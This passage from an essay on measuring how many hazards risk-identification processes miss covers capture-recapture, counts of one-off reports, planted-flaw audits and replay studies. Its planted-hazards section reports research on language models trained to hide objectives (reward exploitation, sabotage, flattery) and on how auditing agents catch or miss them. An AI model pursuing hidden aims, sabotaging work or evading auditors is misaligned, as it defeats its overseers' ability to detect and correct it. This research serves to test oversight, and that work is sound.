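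Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the formula to two contractors competing to supply equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. One contractor had recorded 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 46.9. Together they had found 46, so the estimate implies that they missed less than one. That is hard to believe, since both followed the same safety standard and relied on HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so they could have missed the same hazards. Halfway through the project, a different auditor had compared the contractors' lists and estimated a total of 67.5. The designs matured after that, which may explain some of the difference, but matching hazards also takes judgement. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other had three entries, including poor training.

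*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a very different result from a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One group of five staff spent two hours on a "What if?" study and found 61 risks. A similar group spent six hours on a version of FMEA and found 72. Fewer than half of each group's risks matched the other's, and the estimated total was 190, so together the groups had probably missed about 80.

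Even 190 may be too low. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. Both groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only the service's own tasks. Both largely missed problems in communicating with family doctors, which earlier investigations had found to be serious. One group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

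More teams would help. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were much too low. However, *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found in simulations that a version that corrects for small numbers led to better decisions about whether to reinspect software than the usual practice of never reinspecting it.

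The main drawback is the time the extra searching takes. The defence contractors each spent about 350 hours on three tasks related to finding hazards, while the ten people at the warfarin service spent about 40 hours in total. A developer could use the method to test whether lists discourage people from looking further, by giving some teams the EU Code's four specified risks and others only open prompts, then comparing what they found outside those four. It would have to compare the findings themselves rather than estimates of how many hazards the teams missed, because teams that share a list will have more hazards in common, which lowers the estimate even if they have missed more.

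### The share of one-off findings

A company that receives a steady flow of complaints or incident reports can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type, without a second team. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has sorted 200 reports by type, and 12 of them are each the only one of their type. The chance is then about 12 in 200, or 6 per cent.

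To see why, imagine that each of the 200 reports in turn had arrived last. For 188 of them, the company would already have had another report of the same type. The other 12, or 6 per cent, would have been the first of their type. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies this estimate to software testing and points out that its inverse gives the expected wait for a new type, which here is about 17 more reports.

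The method assumes that every report is an independent draw from the same unchanging mixture. An AI company changes the mixture whenever it updates its model. A count of ChatGPT complaints up to 23 April 2025 would not have helped predict problems with the flattering version that OpenAI released over the next two days. The mixture also changes if a company keeps its model but finds new customers, as when lonely people start using an AI language tutor for companionship. Reports are not independent when a newspaper story prompts fifty people to report the same problem.

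Small samples are a further problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit on the error for any chosen confidence level, whatever the mixture. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 36 percentage points for 200 reports, which is too large to be useful, and about 5 points for 10,000. The error is usually much smaller, but a company with 200 reports should give little weight to the difference between 6 per cent and 4 per cent.

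The estimate also depends on how people sort the reports. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that counting paraphrases as separate types makes the estimate too high. If eight of the twelve one-off complaints turn out to be familiar problems in unusual words, the estimate falls from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. Categories that are too broad make it too low. If the maker of Maria's chatbot used the four categories on its complaints form, each would hold hundreds of complaints, so there would be no one-offs and the estimated chance of a new type would be zero.

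This method takes the least work, since two people could probably sort 200 complaints in a couple of days. A regulator would need only the two totals from each company, but it would have to check a sample of the sorting, because a company could improve its figure by using vaguer headings. The method could also help to estimate how quickly lists go out of date. If the share of one-offs stayed below 1 per cent for a year, an annual revision would probably be enough. If it jumped to 10 per cent after every new model, the OECD would have a stronger case for leaving the list out of a document that takes years to change.

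### Planted hazards

Testers can also hide a known flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues did this with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams discovered the model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

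Human auditors cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the same challenge repeatedly. It found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when the researchers ran many agents at once and combined their findings. Another agent, built to search widely, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

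Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 altered models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained four models to show each one without confessing to it. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the altered model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

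Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2 per cent for models trained on examples of the behaviour and given the stronger training. Some failures in tests like this may also occur because the behaviour wasn't planted successfully. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly behaved as documented. That check used a smaller base model than the one behind the main results, so it doesn't show how many of the 56 were faulty.

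In some runs, the agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri, Anthropic's automated tester, had already held with the model. Petri had worked from a list of 106 standard instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. With the summaries, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. It also questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of the runs where it read the summaries, it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped the agent find what Petri was good at finding but distracted it from some other problems, which is roughly what critics of lists fear.

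People still made a large difference in a test at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations in one report. As with OpenAI's alerts, the failure was in recognising evidence that had already been recorded. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this was an easy case.

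Auditors do best when they know what kind of flaw to expect. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but its instructions had named the three kinds of problem to report. A simple program written for those three kinds found all 24. Counting only the planted flaws would have made Astra look nearly perfect, but it also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Of its checkable reports, 60 per cent failed the researchers' test, mostly because the effects were real but small.

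A planted flaw cannot fully stand in for one that nobody has imagined, because somebody has to imagine a flaw to plant it. The test measures whether auditors can find something they do not know about, which is a weaker achievement than finding something nobody knows about. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot. Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberate training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a flaw that arises by accident may be more diffuse. Their auditor reliably found a model that tried to make users emotionally attached, because the attempts showed in ordinary replies, but it could not have found that Maria stops seeing her friends. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, since auditors who miss planted flaws will probably miss stranger ones too.

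With that caution, planted flaws can also give a rough estimate of the number of real ones. If auditors find seven of ten planted flaws and also 14 real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there are about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real flaws, about six of which they have not found.

These tests take little time to run. Liu and Yang's audits took a median of 16 minutes, and Treutlein's human auditor needed two hours, though training the altered models takes more work. A regulator would need the developer's help to alter a private model, but it could compare auditing firms using public ones. To test whether lists narrow a search, it could give some auditors a list that includes the planted flaw, others a list that omits it, and the rest no list. If auditors with the incomplete list did worse than those with none, the critics of lists would be right. Those planting the flaws should include outsiders,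 such as a psychiatrist, because AI researchers tend to plant what other AI researchers would look for.

### Replaying the records

Testing a process on real past surprises avoids the problem of artificial flaws. In a replay study, assessors receive only the records that existed before a known surprise and decide whether anything needs attention. Suokas and Pyy's scoring of hazard studies came close to this design, and so did a test that applied the International Health Regulations' four questions to past outbreaks, but knowledge of the outcomes may have influenced both.

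A better study would hide real warnings among ordinary records. Suppose assessors receive ten files that end just before a serious incident and 90 from periods when nothing happened. If they flag seven of the ten and nine of the 90, they are finding most of the warnings with few false alarms, but if they flag the same seven and 60 of the 90, they are hardly doing better than chance. To guard against hindsight, the organisers should choose the records by a fixed rule, such as every alert from the previous 60 days. They should also decide what counts as a correct answer before the study starts, as Liu and Yang did for their audits.

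An AI assessor may also have read about the incident during training. Changing names and dates helps a little, but a model could still recognise 1,200 agents using a package store as a message board. The organisers could use a model trained before the incident became public, although it would be less capable than the ones companies now use. Incidents that never became public would be better, and companies have some on file. In either case, the organisers should ask the model afterwards whether it recognises the events, and discard the result if it does.

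Liu and Yang's study shows why comparison groups matter here too. They asked Astra for unexpected patterns in models trained on earlier patients, then checked whether the patterns held in later patients. Of Astra's 601 patterns, 11 per cent held, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen patterns. When the researchers first discarded patterns that did not fit the earlier patients' data, 33 per cent of Astra's held, compared with 30 per cent from an ordinary statistical search. The trial data had been public for years, so Astra may also have been exposed to some of the results.

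Most of the work is in assembling the files, which could take an investigator weeks for a large incident. Companies would also have to release embarrassing records, so a regulator with the power to demand them could run such a study more easily than an outside researcher. The study could begin with OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026. One group of assessors would get only the records, a second would also get a list of risks that includes unauthorised coordination between agents, and a third would get the records and a rule to pause whenever agents use a tool for something its owners never intended. If only the group with the list stopped the test, the lack of a name for the hazard was probably the main problem in June. If the group with the rule did equally well, OpenAI could have managed without the name.

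### Scoring old predictions

Conservation scientists have checked their own forecasts. Every year a group of them carries out a horizon scan, which *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines as a systematic search for important threats and opportunities that a field does not yet recognise well. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 topics from the first scan, in 2009. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had gone on to have widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

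Eleven out of 15 is a good record for topics that were obscure when the group chose them. But the group scored its own choices, and the score measures how often a named topic came to matter, not how many important topics the group left out. To count omissions, somebody else would have to list the developments that mattered most over the decade and look for each one in the 2009 scan. It would also help to know how many of 15 topics picked at random from 2009 journals would have come to matter.

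A process can identify a risk and still miss important effects. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* looks back at a scan from 2020. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, participants in the earlier scan had identified the risk of diseases passing from animals to people, but they had not considered how such a pandemic might affect conservation. The 2026 scan proposes a review about every five years.

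Scoring predictions takes little work, but it normally requires a wait of several years. AI regulators could start sooner because they already have lists from 2024, including the first draft of the EU's Code, NIST's Profile and Hugging Face's alternative. An independent panel could choose the most serious AI incidents since then by a fixed rule and check which lists had covered each one, allowing for how broad each entry was. The scores would be better evidence than the break-in at Hugging Face alone about which speculative risks belong on a compulsory list.
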